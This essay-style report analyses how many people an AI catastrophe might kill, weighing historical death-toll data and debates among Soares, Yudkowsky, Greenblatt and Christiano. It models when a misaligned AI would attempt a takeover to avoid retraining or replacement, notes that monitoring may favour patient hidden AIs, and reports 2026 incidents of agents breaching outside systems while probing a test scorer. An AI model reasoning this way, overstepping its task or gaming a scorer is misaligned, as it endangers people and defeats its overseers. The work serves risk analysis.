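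Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, which limited their size, while wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. A war with superintelligence might be more like a war between states, which counts in Levin's favour. But a simple model that treats a war as a series of these upward and downward jumps reproduces the actual sizes of both kinds of war, which form a continuous spread. Sudden collapses at many different levels of violence do not by themselves produce two peaks in the distribution of war sizes.

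### Overkill and the time it takes to get there

The overkill argument produces two peaks in the distribution of deaths under fairly weak assumptions. Let K be the number of people an AI would kill if the supply of victims were unlimited. Actual deaths are K or the world's population, whichever is smaller. Suppose K is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between a thousand and a quadrillion (10³ to 10¹⁵). The world has about 8.2 billion people, so K lands between 1% and 99% of the population only about 17% of the time. It falls below that range 41% of the time and above it 42% of the time. The second peak appears only because every value of K above the population gives the same outcome, in which everyone dies.

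The argument is weak because it treats K as a matter of luck. A capable AI can choose whom to attack, whereas an aircraft does not choose its angle of impact. If the AI wants to destroy one country's army or hold one region, more power may help it to kill 3% of humanity and no more. The nuclear example also shows that the power to kill need not lead to deaths, since the states that could destroy tens of thousands of city centres have not destroyed any since 1945.

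The chance of an outcome in the middle depends on how quickly AI crosses that range, as well as on how narrow the range looks on a chart of possible outcomes. If the number of people an AI could kill grew tenfold each month, it would go from 1% of humanity to everyone in two months. If it grew tenfold every five years, this would take a decade. Levin's own example, the nuclear build-up, took decades. With a made-up 2% yearly chance of war, the chance of a war during the crossing would be about 0.3% if it took two months and 18% if it took ten years.

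Several AIs with comparable power could make human extinction either less or more likely. One of them might protect people whom another wanted to kill, or might need human allies, and a war between them could devastate some regions and leave others alone. Such a war would probably look much like an ordinary one, with a wide range of possible death tolls. But Greenblatt warns in notes for Redwood Research that AIs caught in an industrial race, and unable to coordinate, might each find that keeping humans alive takes too many resources.

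Irrationality makes outcomes harder to predict but does not clearly make extinction more likely. It weakens the hope that an AI would spare people because doing so would take few resources. But killing the last 1% of a species that lives on every continent would take a long and coherent effort, and a deluded system might attack too early, lose interest or make mistakes that give it away. Levin also gives no figures for how often today's defiant systems are deranged rather than pursuing some ordinary goal.

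### Airliner accidents

The accident records seem at first to support Levin's analogy. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *Survivability of Accidents Involving Part 121 U.S. Air Carrier Operations* (2001) examined 568 airline accidents between 1983 and 2000. More than 80% of the people aboard survived in 528 of them, and at most 20% survived in 34. Only six accidents fell in between. The 34 accidents with the fewest survivors made up nearly half of the 71 that killed anyone aboard.

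Worldwide figures support the same conclusion. *Survivability of occupants in commercial passenger aircraft accidents* (Ekman and Debacker, 2018) studied 2,100 accidents from 1990 to 2014 and found an average survival rate of 86.3%. Excluding accidents that killed everyone on board raises the rate to 95.6%, which implies that those accidents account for about 70% of the average death rate.

Most of the 568 accidents, however, never threatened the whole aircraft. Many involved turbulence that seriously injured one or two people, or planes that bumped into each other on the ground. The 568 also include cargo flights, where a crew of two or three can easily live or die together. Crashes that endangered everyone aboard are a better comparison for a conflict with superintelligence. The NTSB lists 26 passenger accidents that involved a fire, at least one death or serious injury, and substantial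 damage to the aircraft.

| Boundaries between the groups | Few died | In between | Nearly all died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% dead | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| 1% and 99% dead (Levin's) | 7 | 12 | 7 |

With Levin's boundaries, the middle group is the largest. It includes the crashes at Sioux City in 1989, which killed 111 of 296 people, and at LaGuardia in 1992, which killed 27 of 51. The Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) has a longer series, to 2017, with a similar pattern. Of its 35 serious accidents, ten killed nobody, nine killed everybody and 16 killed some of the people aboard. Almost half of serious crashes therefore fall between 1% and 99% killed, a range to which Levin's forecast gives 8%. He is right that few crashes kill close to half the people aboard.

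The 26 accidents also illustrate the threshold he has in mind. Investigators judged seven of the crashes unsurvivable because the impact forces exceeded what a human body can tolerate, and one of the 751 people in them survived. In the other 19, 77% of people survived.

This threshold is so sharp partly because everyone aboard is inside the same small structure, but even there the danger is uneven. UK CAA's *Analysis of Structural Factors Influencing the Survivability of Occupants in Aeroplane Accidents* (1996) divides each aircraft into zones because the severity of an impact "can vary markedly throughout the aircraft", and flying debris may kill one passenger and leave the next unhurt. About 38% of occupants died in the 42 survivable accidents it analyses. People on Earth are far more scattered than passengers in a cabin, so an accidental hazard would probably affect them even more unevenly.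 A deliberate attacker differs from an accident because it could search for survivors.

### The death tolls of wars, epidemics and disasters

Death tolls in past wars between states do not cluster at two extremes. According to *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the 51 deadliest of these wars from 1823 to 2003 are consistent with a *power law*, in which the chance that a war kills at least x people is proportional to a fixed power of x. The fitted power is −0.53, so wars at least ten times as deadly are about 30% as common, and the curve has one long tail with no second peak.

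Large wars also don't seem to need a special cause. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) simulates wars as collections of many separate violent events, with sizes drawn from a steeper power law than the one for whole wars. The simulated totals fall in the range observed in real wars.

Evidence on epidemics is more disputed. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) covers 2,500 years of outbreaks and concludes that their death tolls are so fat-tailed that the fitted curve has no finite average, so the few largest events outweigh all the rest. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) finds that a log-normal curve, which has a thinner tail, fits the same 72 epidemics about as well. The record is short and mixes ancient outbreaks with modern ones, so the data may not settle which curve is right, but both are smooth.

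*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) provides the closest thing to statistical evidence for Levin's jumps. It tests for "Dragon Kings", extreme events that are too large for the curve that fits the others and may have a different cause, and finds significant outliers among epidemic deaths. An epidemic that escapes the usual controls might well be such an event. But the tests are very sensitive to the curve chosen for the ordinary events, and the two papers on epidemics disagree about which curve to use.

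The evidence is weakest for famine. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) pools drought with floods, earthquakes, epidemics and transport accidents, and the tail of the combined death tolls falls off at nearly the same rate as the tail for wars. If famines followed a different pattern, the pooled figure would probably not show it.

A crude extrapolation shows how far Levin's forecast departs from this record. Suppose the curve for interstate wars continued up to the size of today's population, and any disaster that would exceed that size killed everyone. Then about 9% of disasters that killed at least 1% of people would kill everybody, because 100^(−0.53) is 0.09. The equivalent figure in Levin's forecast is 78% (29 out of 37).

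On the extrapolated curve, extinction would still account for about 47% of expected deaths, and disasters that killed between 1% and 99% of people would account for about as many. A model with only an extinction term would therefore leave out roughly half of the expected deaths, compared with about a tenth on Levin's forecast.

The extrapolation is a poor forecast because it goes about 500 times beyond the Second World War, the largest war in the data, and counts only battle deaths. The historical record also cannot rule out a second peak at the highest death tolls, because none of these wars or epidemics involved an attacker that was able to kill everyone and wanted to. But the record does suggest that such a peak would have to come from something new about superintelligence, since ordinary disasters, including ones in which defences collapsed, have not produced one.

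### What the three groups hide

Levin's 63% for "under 1%" includes disasters that kill tens of millions of people, because 1% of humanity is about 80 million. The Second World War killed 16.6 million people in battle, by the count that Clauset and colleagues use. The same number of deaths today would be 0.2% of the population, which falls in the same group as a future in which AI harms nobody. Including civilians, the war killed about 3% of the people then alive, and a disaster that killed the same share now would fall in the middle row.

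This grouping barely affects a calculation of expected deaths, because the whole top row can add at most 0.63 percentage points. It matters more if severity includes the loss of human control, since a takeover that killed almost no one would also belong in the top row. Levin seems to leave such takeovers out. His estimate that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average follows if every takeover falls in the lower two rows and the middle row averages 50% dead (33/37 ≈ 0.89).

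The 29% has the opposite problem, because it combines extinction with the survival of a few captives. Anyone who values humanity's survival for its own sake needs separate estimates of the two. If captivity made up a third of the 29%, the chance of extinction would be about 19%. If the captives' lives were worse than death, even counting the full 29% as extinction would understate the loss.

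## Why a misaligned AI might leave many people alive

Levin's argument mostly covers the period when people can still fight back. After a *takeover*, in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans, the survivors' fate depends on the systems' goals and how much the systems would lose by leaving people alone.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives the usual reason for expecting everyone to die. He imagines an AI that is completely indifferent to humans and can pursue its goals better with more energy and matter. It could get energy by burning living things, which by Soares's recollection would release about ten times as much energy per square metre of ground as the sunlight that falls there in a day. It could get far more from the Sun by enclosing it in solar collectors (a *Dyson sphere*), which would leave the Earth to freeze. The AI could do both, because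 it gains from any source that yields more energy than it takes to collect. Humans would die as a side effect of the construction work.

Soares thinks such an AI would also have a motive to remove people, because a species that has just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. He expects that taking humans apart would be easier than watching all of them forever. A reader of his post objected that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. This objection is convincing for an AI that already controls the Sun's output, but less so for one that has only just won and has few machines.

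Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived. He says the remaining horses exist because some people enjoy having them, and he accepts that an AI that enjoyed having humans around would not kill them. His argument therefore applies only to an AI with no concern for people at all, and the dispute is about how likely such an AI is.

### The price of sparing people

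Both sides agree that sparing people would take very little of an AI's resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates that an AI leaving a gap in its Dyson sphere for the Earth would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sunlight it could collect. He compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault could easily afford but has no reason to give.

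Yudkowsky was responding to the argument that AIs will ignore the Earth because the solar system is so large. He says that its size hardly matters, and that everything depends on whether the AI wants to help. If it did, even a small solar system would have enough resources to keep people alive. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

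He also doubts that people could pay for their sunlight. In economic theory, two countries can both gain from trade even if one produces everything more efficiently, but this assumes that both go on existing. Europeans could gain more by taking land from Native Americans than by trading with them, and a horse's owner may do better to sell it to a glue factory than to keep feeding it.

Greenblatt accepts that keeping people alive would take a tiny share of an AI's resources, and he draws a more hopeful conclusion from this. In his notes for Redwood Research, he says the AI would mainly lose time. AIs that expanded their industry as fast as possible would probably wreck the climate, and protecting people would slow them down, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. For AIs that planned to spread across other galaxies, he puts the loss at well under a billionth of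 the resources they could eventually reach. (As a rough check, one year is a ten-billionth of ten billion years.) Keeping people only as *uploads*, digital copies of their brains, might take a trillionth. An AI with a faint wish to keep humans alive might also boil the oceans and put everyone in a shelter.

A very weak motive could therefore be enough to save people from industrial expansion, but only if the AI is patient. Suppose it discounted the future at 1% a year, the rate Jones's planner uses for impatience. If it delayed for a month, it would then lose about 0.08% of everything it valued, more than 800,000 times a billionth. Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs would also have less reason to take over and would be more willing to accept deals from humans.

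A weak motive could also fail in an industrial race between AIs, or because an AI never got round to acting on it. People and organisations are bad at doing tiny things that take few resources but are unrelated to their main work, even when they would quite like to. Greenblatt thinks such neglect is unlikely for AIs in the middle of a huge industrial project, but he doesn't rule it out.

### Greenblatt's estimate

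Greenblatt separates the deaths in a takeover into three causes. His guesses for each, given that a takeover happens, are:

| Cause | A large share of people die | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | no figure, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

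He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive fails for one of the reasons above. That leaves about a 70% chance that people are safe from industrial expansion. He also allows a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, where the AIs would devote more than a thousandth of their resources to keeping people alive, and some chance that the AIs don't want to expand quickly. Both make survival more likely. Averaged over all these cases, he estimates that expansion kills about 30% of people, and half of that comes from the cases where everyone dies.

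If the three causes are independent, the extinction figures in the table combine to between 22% and 23%. Greenblatt gives a round figure of 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 50%. Counting only extinction would miss about half of the expected deaths.

The least certain part is the takeover itself, which Greenblatt says could kill most people or almost nobody. One reader argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity should release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots to replace human workers. Leaders of human coups avoid mass killing because they want subjects to rule over, but an AI would not need any. Greenblatt replied that an AI could build up power gradually, and that killing people early would invite a stronger response. Sparing people might also help it keep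 human allies for a while. He also asks how much better its odds of taking over would be if it killed 90% of people instead of 30%, and nobody in the discussion has a good answer.

Greenblatt's definitions are unusual, and they affect the numbers. "Death" includes changing people without their informed consent in a way that they would consider as bad as dying, or that turns them into someone else. If an AI rewired everyone's brains to make them approve of it, Greenblatt would count them all as dead, but he would count people who agreed to become uploads as alive. "Extinction" means that every human is dead, in this sense, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. A captive population that dwindled to nothing in 200 years would therefore be extinct, but one that was still having children after 300 years would not.

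In the discussion under the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and of something like extinction to about 25%. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction. If the 25% refers to expansion alone and his other figures stay the same, the chance of extinction from all causes rises to about 32% and expected deaths to about 56%.

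In an earlier comment on Soares's post, he had first given a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then cut this to about 20%, with a 40% chance that it would kill more than half. These are all considered opinions with no data behind them, so differences of a few percentage points aren't meaningful.

### How hard it is to care a little

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that a takeover has about a 50% rather than a 99% chance of killing billions of people. He suggested that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping strangers and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. When the gain is so small, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would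 matter more than the resources.

Christiano expects advanced AIs to have messy preferences, as people do, and thinks some would probably concern the civilisation that built them. He could accept an estimate of 50% for the chance that an AI would care a bit, but he thinks 10% is too low. Most of the deaths he fears have causes other than indifference, the likeliest being conflict between powerful AIs. Moving a few days faster would gain the AIs nothing as a group, but it could win one of them a much larger share. A weak AI might also kill people to carry out a threat or to make sure they stayed defeated, and an AI might want something that rules out human survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

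Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. Yudkowsky agrees. In the *Transcript* of a question session for the Bankless podcast, he accepts that a very small amount of care would be enough to spare people, but he compares instilling it to making a computer run Windows 11 a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require someone to write all of Windows 11.

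The comparison works if concern for humans is one exact thing that an AI either has or lacks. *Niceness is unnatural*, an earlier essay by Soares, supports this view by arguing that many details of human kindness depend on how humans happened to evolve, and that a very different mind would fill in those details differently. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion. If ten separate accidents each made humans a little kinder, other minds will probably have some such accidents of their own. Developers also train AI systems on text written by people and train them to be helpful, which seems at least as likely as natural selection to produce a little kindness.

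Good behaviour in today's systems would not settle whether a misaligned AI would leave people alive. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, warns against assuming that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time must be 95% nice. Most of the possible reasons for its behaviour would not lead it to set anything aside for humans later. This is a fair warning about chatbots, but Christiano's argument requires only a trillionth of an AI's concern to be for humans.

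The harder question for Christiano is what an AI that cared about people would want for them. Soares argued that most of the many ways to satisfy a weaker creature's preferences would ruin the creature. An AI might grant people's wishes before they were wise enough to use them well, or reshape people into something it liked better. Christiano answered that anyone trying to help would notice if the creatures hated the help, and would try something else. The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards thinking that an AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them. Greenblatt would count many of those people as dead, so part of this disagreement is about what to call the outcome.

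Another objection, from one of Greenblatt's readers, is that an AI might care a little about human survival and still not give up even a small share of its resources for it. Saving the Earth might take only a billionth of all reachable galaxies, but that could still be a whole galaxy. Somebody who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their money on apples. Likewise, an AI deciding what to do with each galaxy in turn might rank human survival quite highly but never choose it. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources, however large that share was in absolute terms. He said most people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

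His reply describes humans well, but the reader doubted that an AI trained by reinforcement (rewarding whatever behaviour works) would have the same attitude. Whether it would matters more to the estimate than exactly how many resources it would take to spare people. If an AI compares only the best uses of each piece of matter, it has no reason to spare people just because doing so takes few resources.

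### Payment from elsewhere

An AI with no concern for humans might still keep them alive if someone else rewarded it for doing so. Aliens who value human survival might one day do this. A stranger possibility is *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. A civilisation that had solved alignment could run simulations of AIs that believe they have defeated their creators, and reward those that behave kindly. An AI that had really defeated its creators could not be sure it was not in such a simulation, so it might spare humans for the chance of a reward. Matolcsi (2024) defends this idea in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* and traces it to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson.

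Soares does not think anyone would offer an AI enough to keep people alive. The few simulators with resources to spare would have countless other uses for them, and he asks, "Why us, rather than giant gold obelisks?" A reader of Greenblatt's notes argued that if AI kills people in our version of history, it probably does so in nearly all the others, so the few surviving human civilisations would have little to offer.

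Even a willing buyer might not want living, free humans. Another reader suggested that an AI thinking about future customers should store people as uploads, since uploads would suit the widest range of buyers and the AI could rebuild the solar system later. Collectors might prefer a copy in stasis. Soares thinks it plausible that aliens would buy stored copies of human minds, but he notes that this would happen after the AI had killed everyone.

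Greenblatt's estimate relies heavily on trade. In the later discussion, he gave about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about people for their own sake to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on them. He gave about a 75% chance that trade would give AIs a reason to do so, provided that they care about this kind of trade and nobody offers them more for something else. If those conditions held and the two reasons were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84%, almost exactly his original 85%. Without trade, the chance would be 35%, leaving people unprotected from industrial expansion in about two thirds of takeovers.

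Greenblatt admits that the two probabilities are connected, because both depend on how natural it is for minds to be kind. A reader who gave these motives a combined probability of at most 10% to 15% would reach a forecast close to Yudkowsky's. So the dispute about whether takeovers kill everyone is mostly about this one number, which people who have thought hard about it put anywhere from near zero to 85%.

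### Where the survivors belong

Yudkowsky and Soares think survival is a remote possibility and wouldn't be much comfort. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also from their book's supplement, compares building superintelligence to drinking poison. A brilliant doctor might save the drinker's life but leave them paralysed from the neck down, and that chance is no reason to drink the poison. Another page, *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, adds that it would be horrible for an AI to keep people as historical relics.

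Levin grouped this outcome, a few people living in something like a zoo, with extinction. Greenblatt's survivors might instead number billions, and some might live comfortably, but the AIs would still hold all the power. The table below scores such outcomes on three scales of severity. The welfare column uses Jones's utility function with γ = 2 and a 2% discount rate, assumes that nobody replaces the dead, and compares each outcome with a successful AI future of 10% growth.

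| Outcome after a takeover | Severity in deaths | Severity in welfare | Severity in human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 captives survive | over 0.99 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Half of humanity dies, the rest live at today's American average for ever | 0.5 | 0.56 | about 1 |
| Nobody dies, everyone lives at today's American average for ever | 0 | 0.12 | about 1 |

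The 0.12 in the last row is the loss from stagnation. Living at today's American average forever is worth 300 units of utility, compared with 341.7 if AI succeeds. Jones's utility function depends only on consumption, so the planner would give no weight to the permanent loss of self-government.

If an AI kept only a small group of people captive, the outcome would be close to extinction on every scale of value, except for a planner who attaches special value to any future with humans in it. For that planner, 10,000 captives would be enough to secure all of the special value. Even if the captives' lives were worse than death, there would be too few of them to change the total much. People who care most about what humanity has yet to achieve would probably not think that keeping such a group alive had saved much.

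The choice of scale can change the planner's decision. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI takeover at 8% and accepts Greenblatt's original figures. The chance of extinction is then 2%, and the expected loss in deaths is 4.1%. Adding stagnation for the survivors raises the expected loss to 4.6%. All three figures are below Jones's 4.9% cutoff for fast growth without longer lives, so the planner adopts AI. If losing control is as bad as extinction, the expected loss is the full 8% and the planner refuses.

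Greenblatt says his estimate should not change what most people do, because a takeover would probably make the long-run future much worse even if everyone survived it. Christiano takes a similar view, and cares about building a flourishing civilisation as well as about whether people literally die. Both see survival under AI rule as nearly as bad as extinction. A commenter on Soares's post objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares suspects that they would change their minds if they thought about it for longer. For anyone who wouldn't, a takeover that spares most people falls between extinction and no catastrophe, and a model that counts every takeover as extinction would make takeover look about twice as deadly as Greenblatt expects.

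## Failed takeover attempts and deliberate misuse

AI could kill a great many people without a takeover. An AI might try to seize power and fail, or people might use AI as a weapon against one another. Humans would probably still be in charge afterward, so neither disaster has to end in extinction or permanent rule by AI. The probability of a catastrophe of intermediate severity depends largely on how likely these disasters are and how often they lead to something worse.

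### Why an AI might act too early

*Can the AI afford to wait?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a misaligned AI takes a risk if it delays a takeover attempt until it is almost certain to win. Developers may change its goals through further training, by accident or on purpose, or abandon it for a newer, better model. Either would be a disaster for an AI that cares only about its present goals. Failed attempts may therefore be more common than they would be if every misaligned AI behaved well until it was almost certain to win, as people who fear deceptive AI often expect.

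The essay suggests that such an AI would compare how fast its goals are decaying with how fast its chance of success is improving. A simple model with invented numbers shows what follows. Let p be the probability that an attempt would succeed if the AI made it today. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), grow at a rate s a year as the AI becomes more capable. Let h be the yearly rate at which the AI risks losing its chance, so that it can expect to last 1/h years. Waiting a little longer raises p by a proportion s(1 − p) a year, and lowers the probability that the AI is still around by a proportion h a year. If failure and replacement are both worth nothing to the AI, it should act when the two rates are equal, which happens at

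p = 1 − h/s.

If the odds of success double every six months, s is about 1.39, and the model gives these results:

| How long the AI expects to last | Chance of success when it acts | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 93% | 7% |
| 2 years | 64% | 36% |
| 1 year | 28% | 72% |
| Under about 9 months | whatever it is today | may be nearly 100% |

So even a rational AI might act at poor odds if it expected its developer to replace it soon. Rivals would add to the pressure, since another AI that took over first would also end its chances. Suppose an AI expects its developer to replace it after two years on average. An equal risk from rivals would cut its expected time to one year and lower the chance of success it needs before acting from 64% to 28%.

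An AI that can protect its goals from training no longer has to hurry to attempt a takeover. The essay accepts that a very capable AI could probably protect its goals, but raises the question of whether an AI would learn to do so before it became able to attempt a takeover. An AI might also not mind being replaced by a successor with similar goals. The essay guesses that training changes models' goals more often than developers abandon models, though an AI can do less to prevent being abandoned.

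A reader of the essay raised a more basic objection, that an AI has other choices besides waiting and attacking. It could admit that its goals differ from ours and bargain for some of what it wants. In the model, an AI that could get 40% of the value of a takeover by bargaining would never attempt a takeover with a 28% chance of success. This seems a good reason to let AIs make deals, provided they can trust people to keep them. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* adds that many takeover plans take time to carry out and to produce benefits, so an AI that cares mostly about the near future has less reason to try.

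Mistakes would make failed attempts more common than the table suggests. If several AIs estimate their chances differently, the one that overestimates them most will tend to act first. Another reader expected any AI with more than about a 5% chance of taking over the world to be quite rational. The reply was that an AI could understand the world very well and still reason badly about its own future, because its training may never have rewarded that skill. This is plausible, since developers train AI systems mostly on tasks whose results they can check.

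### How many people a failed attempt could kill

Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, thinks that weaker AIs would be likely to kill a higher share of people, because it would be harder for them to be confident of winning otherwise. A much stronger AI could choose gentler methods. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) uses the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 to show that an attacker can take control by killing about 0.01% of a population. The bombing killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, which had 9 million inhabitants, then surrendered. This figure excludes deaths in the days of fighting before the bombing, but several times as many deaths would still be a tiny share.

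An AI less sure of winning would have more reason to keep killing. Greenblatt also thinks an AI with great but not total power might kill most people to make its position safer.

There is a limit to how many people a weak AI can kill without destroying itself, because it needs human workers until robots can replace them. If a pandemic killed enough people, the power stations and data centres that AI depends on would almost certainly shut down, according to a RAND study quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A weak AI might still kill hundreds of millions of people by misjudging a threat or losing control of a weapon. The limit disappears once machines can maintain each other, so the most dangerous AI may be one that no longer needs people but cannot yet defeat them without enormous violence.

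Gradual AI progress lengthens the period in which an AI could kill millions in a takeover attempt and still fail, and it could give several generations of AI a modest chance each of taking over. If three AIs with success chances of 10%, 25% and 50% attempt a takeover in turn, stopping once one succeeds, there is a 90% chance of at least one failed attempt, and about two attempts fail on average.

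Having many different AIs also raises the risk, because only one of them has to benefit from mass death. In Greenblatt's example, if ten AIs each had an independent 5% chance of starting a pandemic, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 40%.

These numbers assume that the AIs decide separately. Thousands of copies of one model might share the same goals and act together as a single attacker with a single attempt. Careful monitoring could also reduce the number of failed attempts without making takeover much less likely. If developers catch and retrain every AI that misbehaves early, the remaining misaligned systems will be those that hide best and wait longest, which would push outcomes back towards the two extremes. But developers would have to catch nearly all the reckless AIs while missing the patient ones, and so far reckless ones have got through.

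### What AI agents did in 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. It later paused part of its training for two weeks.

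On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported at the time that malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 computer systems. Anthropic then halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites over the summer, and that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models.

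None of these incidents was a takeover attempt. The harm was to computer systems and was tiny compared with extinction. The incidents count against the idea that people will see no dangerous behaviour until an AI is ready to take over, since these agents broke rules in the real world long before they could have done so. They are much weaker evidence about a patient AI with large ambitions. An agent pursuing a test score has no reason to wait for years, and its behaviour doesn't show how many other AIs are waiting.

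Detection was also fairly slow. OpenAI took a week to connect the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and more than three months passed between the first of Anthropic's breaches and its announcement. Such delays would matter far more if the agents were releasing something that spreads.

Newer models may also overstep more often. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the model attacked targets outside its task, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the safeguards were off, the test is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would see such attacks, but a fair one to what the model does when nothing stops it.

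### How much AI helps people do harm

Misuse doesn't require an AI with goals of its own. The important quantity is *uplift*, or how much more harm someone can do with AI than without it.

For biology, the best experiment is a randomised trial published in 2026, which tested whether AI helped 153 novices do laboratory work. The core task was completed by 5.2% of those with AI help and 6.6% of those without, which match four successes among 77 people and five among 76. With so few successes, the data are compatible with AI reducing the success rate to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be or nearly tripling it. The trial used models from mid-2025, and no similar trial has tested the much stronger ones released since. Across both groups, about one novice in 17 completed the task, so the trial doesn't show that amateurs are harmless.

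Developers' own assessments of newer models are more worrying. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. On cybersecurity, OpenAI first treated a model as "High" risk in February 2026 and named GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" one in September. It said that only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's full cyber capabilities. These companies are judging their own products, and the two assessments concern different dangers, but both are reasonably consistent with the trial. AI may help skilled teams a lot before it helps beginners much, which would limit the number of possible attackers but make them more capable.

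AI's effect on war is harder to test. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* describes several ways AI could start a war or make one worse. Faster weapons development could convince great powers that whoever falls behind will lose everything. AI could also help create weapons more destructive than nuclear ones, and automated systems could miscalculate or weaken nuclear deterrence. The Federation of American Scientists stresses that AI is entering biology, cyber operations and military decisions at the same time, so the risks can interact.

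Most attackers want to win a war, make money or frighten an enemy, and do not want to die themselves, so the disasters they cause would tend to fall well short of extinction. The table below applies Jones's model to some invented examples, with γ = 2, 10% growth, a 2% discount rate and a population gap that closes at 2% a year.

| Disaster | Severity in welfare | One-off chance that would cancel the gain from AI |
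|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack cuts everyone's consumption by 10% for a year and kills nobody | 0.0003 | none, even if certain |
| A pandemic kills 5% of people | 0.025 | none, even if certain |
| A war kills 20% of people | 0.10 | 49% |
| Everyone dies | 1 | 4.9% |

In the second row, Jones's planner would adopt AI even if it were certain to set off a pandemic that killed 400 million people. Faster growth is worth about 5% of the value of everyone's future, and the pandemic takes away only half as much once the population's recovery is counted. Most people would find this monstrous, partly because the dead would get none of the benefits. The figures also depend on survivors' lives going on as before, but such a pandemic would probably interrupt research, trade and the growth that was supposed to compensate for it.

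Engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and wars could all happen without AI, so only the risk that AI adds should count against adopting it. AI might even reduce some of these risks by improving defences. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), an account of RAND exercises about the world after human-level AI, proposes better biological surveillance and early warning. Other RAND researchers have studied how physical protection could help civilians during a fast-spreading pandemic before vaccines exist. Either measure could matter without stopping an outbreak completely, for example by keeping deaths at 2% instead of 20%, a difference that a single extinction term cannot represent.

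### From mass death to extinction

The research organisation RAND examined how AI could kill everyone in a 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

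Vermeer's team thinks that firing all the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. Even if an AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few to irradiate all the world's farmland.

A pandemic came closer to causing extinction. The team thinks that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone who caught them, but the attacker would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the species. To reduce 800,000 survivors to 5,000, an attacker would have to kill more than 99% of them, and they would be the hardest people to find. Killing them would hardly change the severity as measured by deaths, which would already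 be 0.9999, but it would determine almost all of the severity for someone who values humanity's survival in itself.

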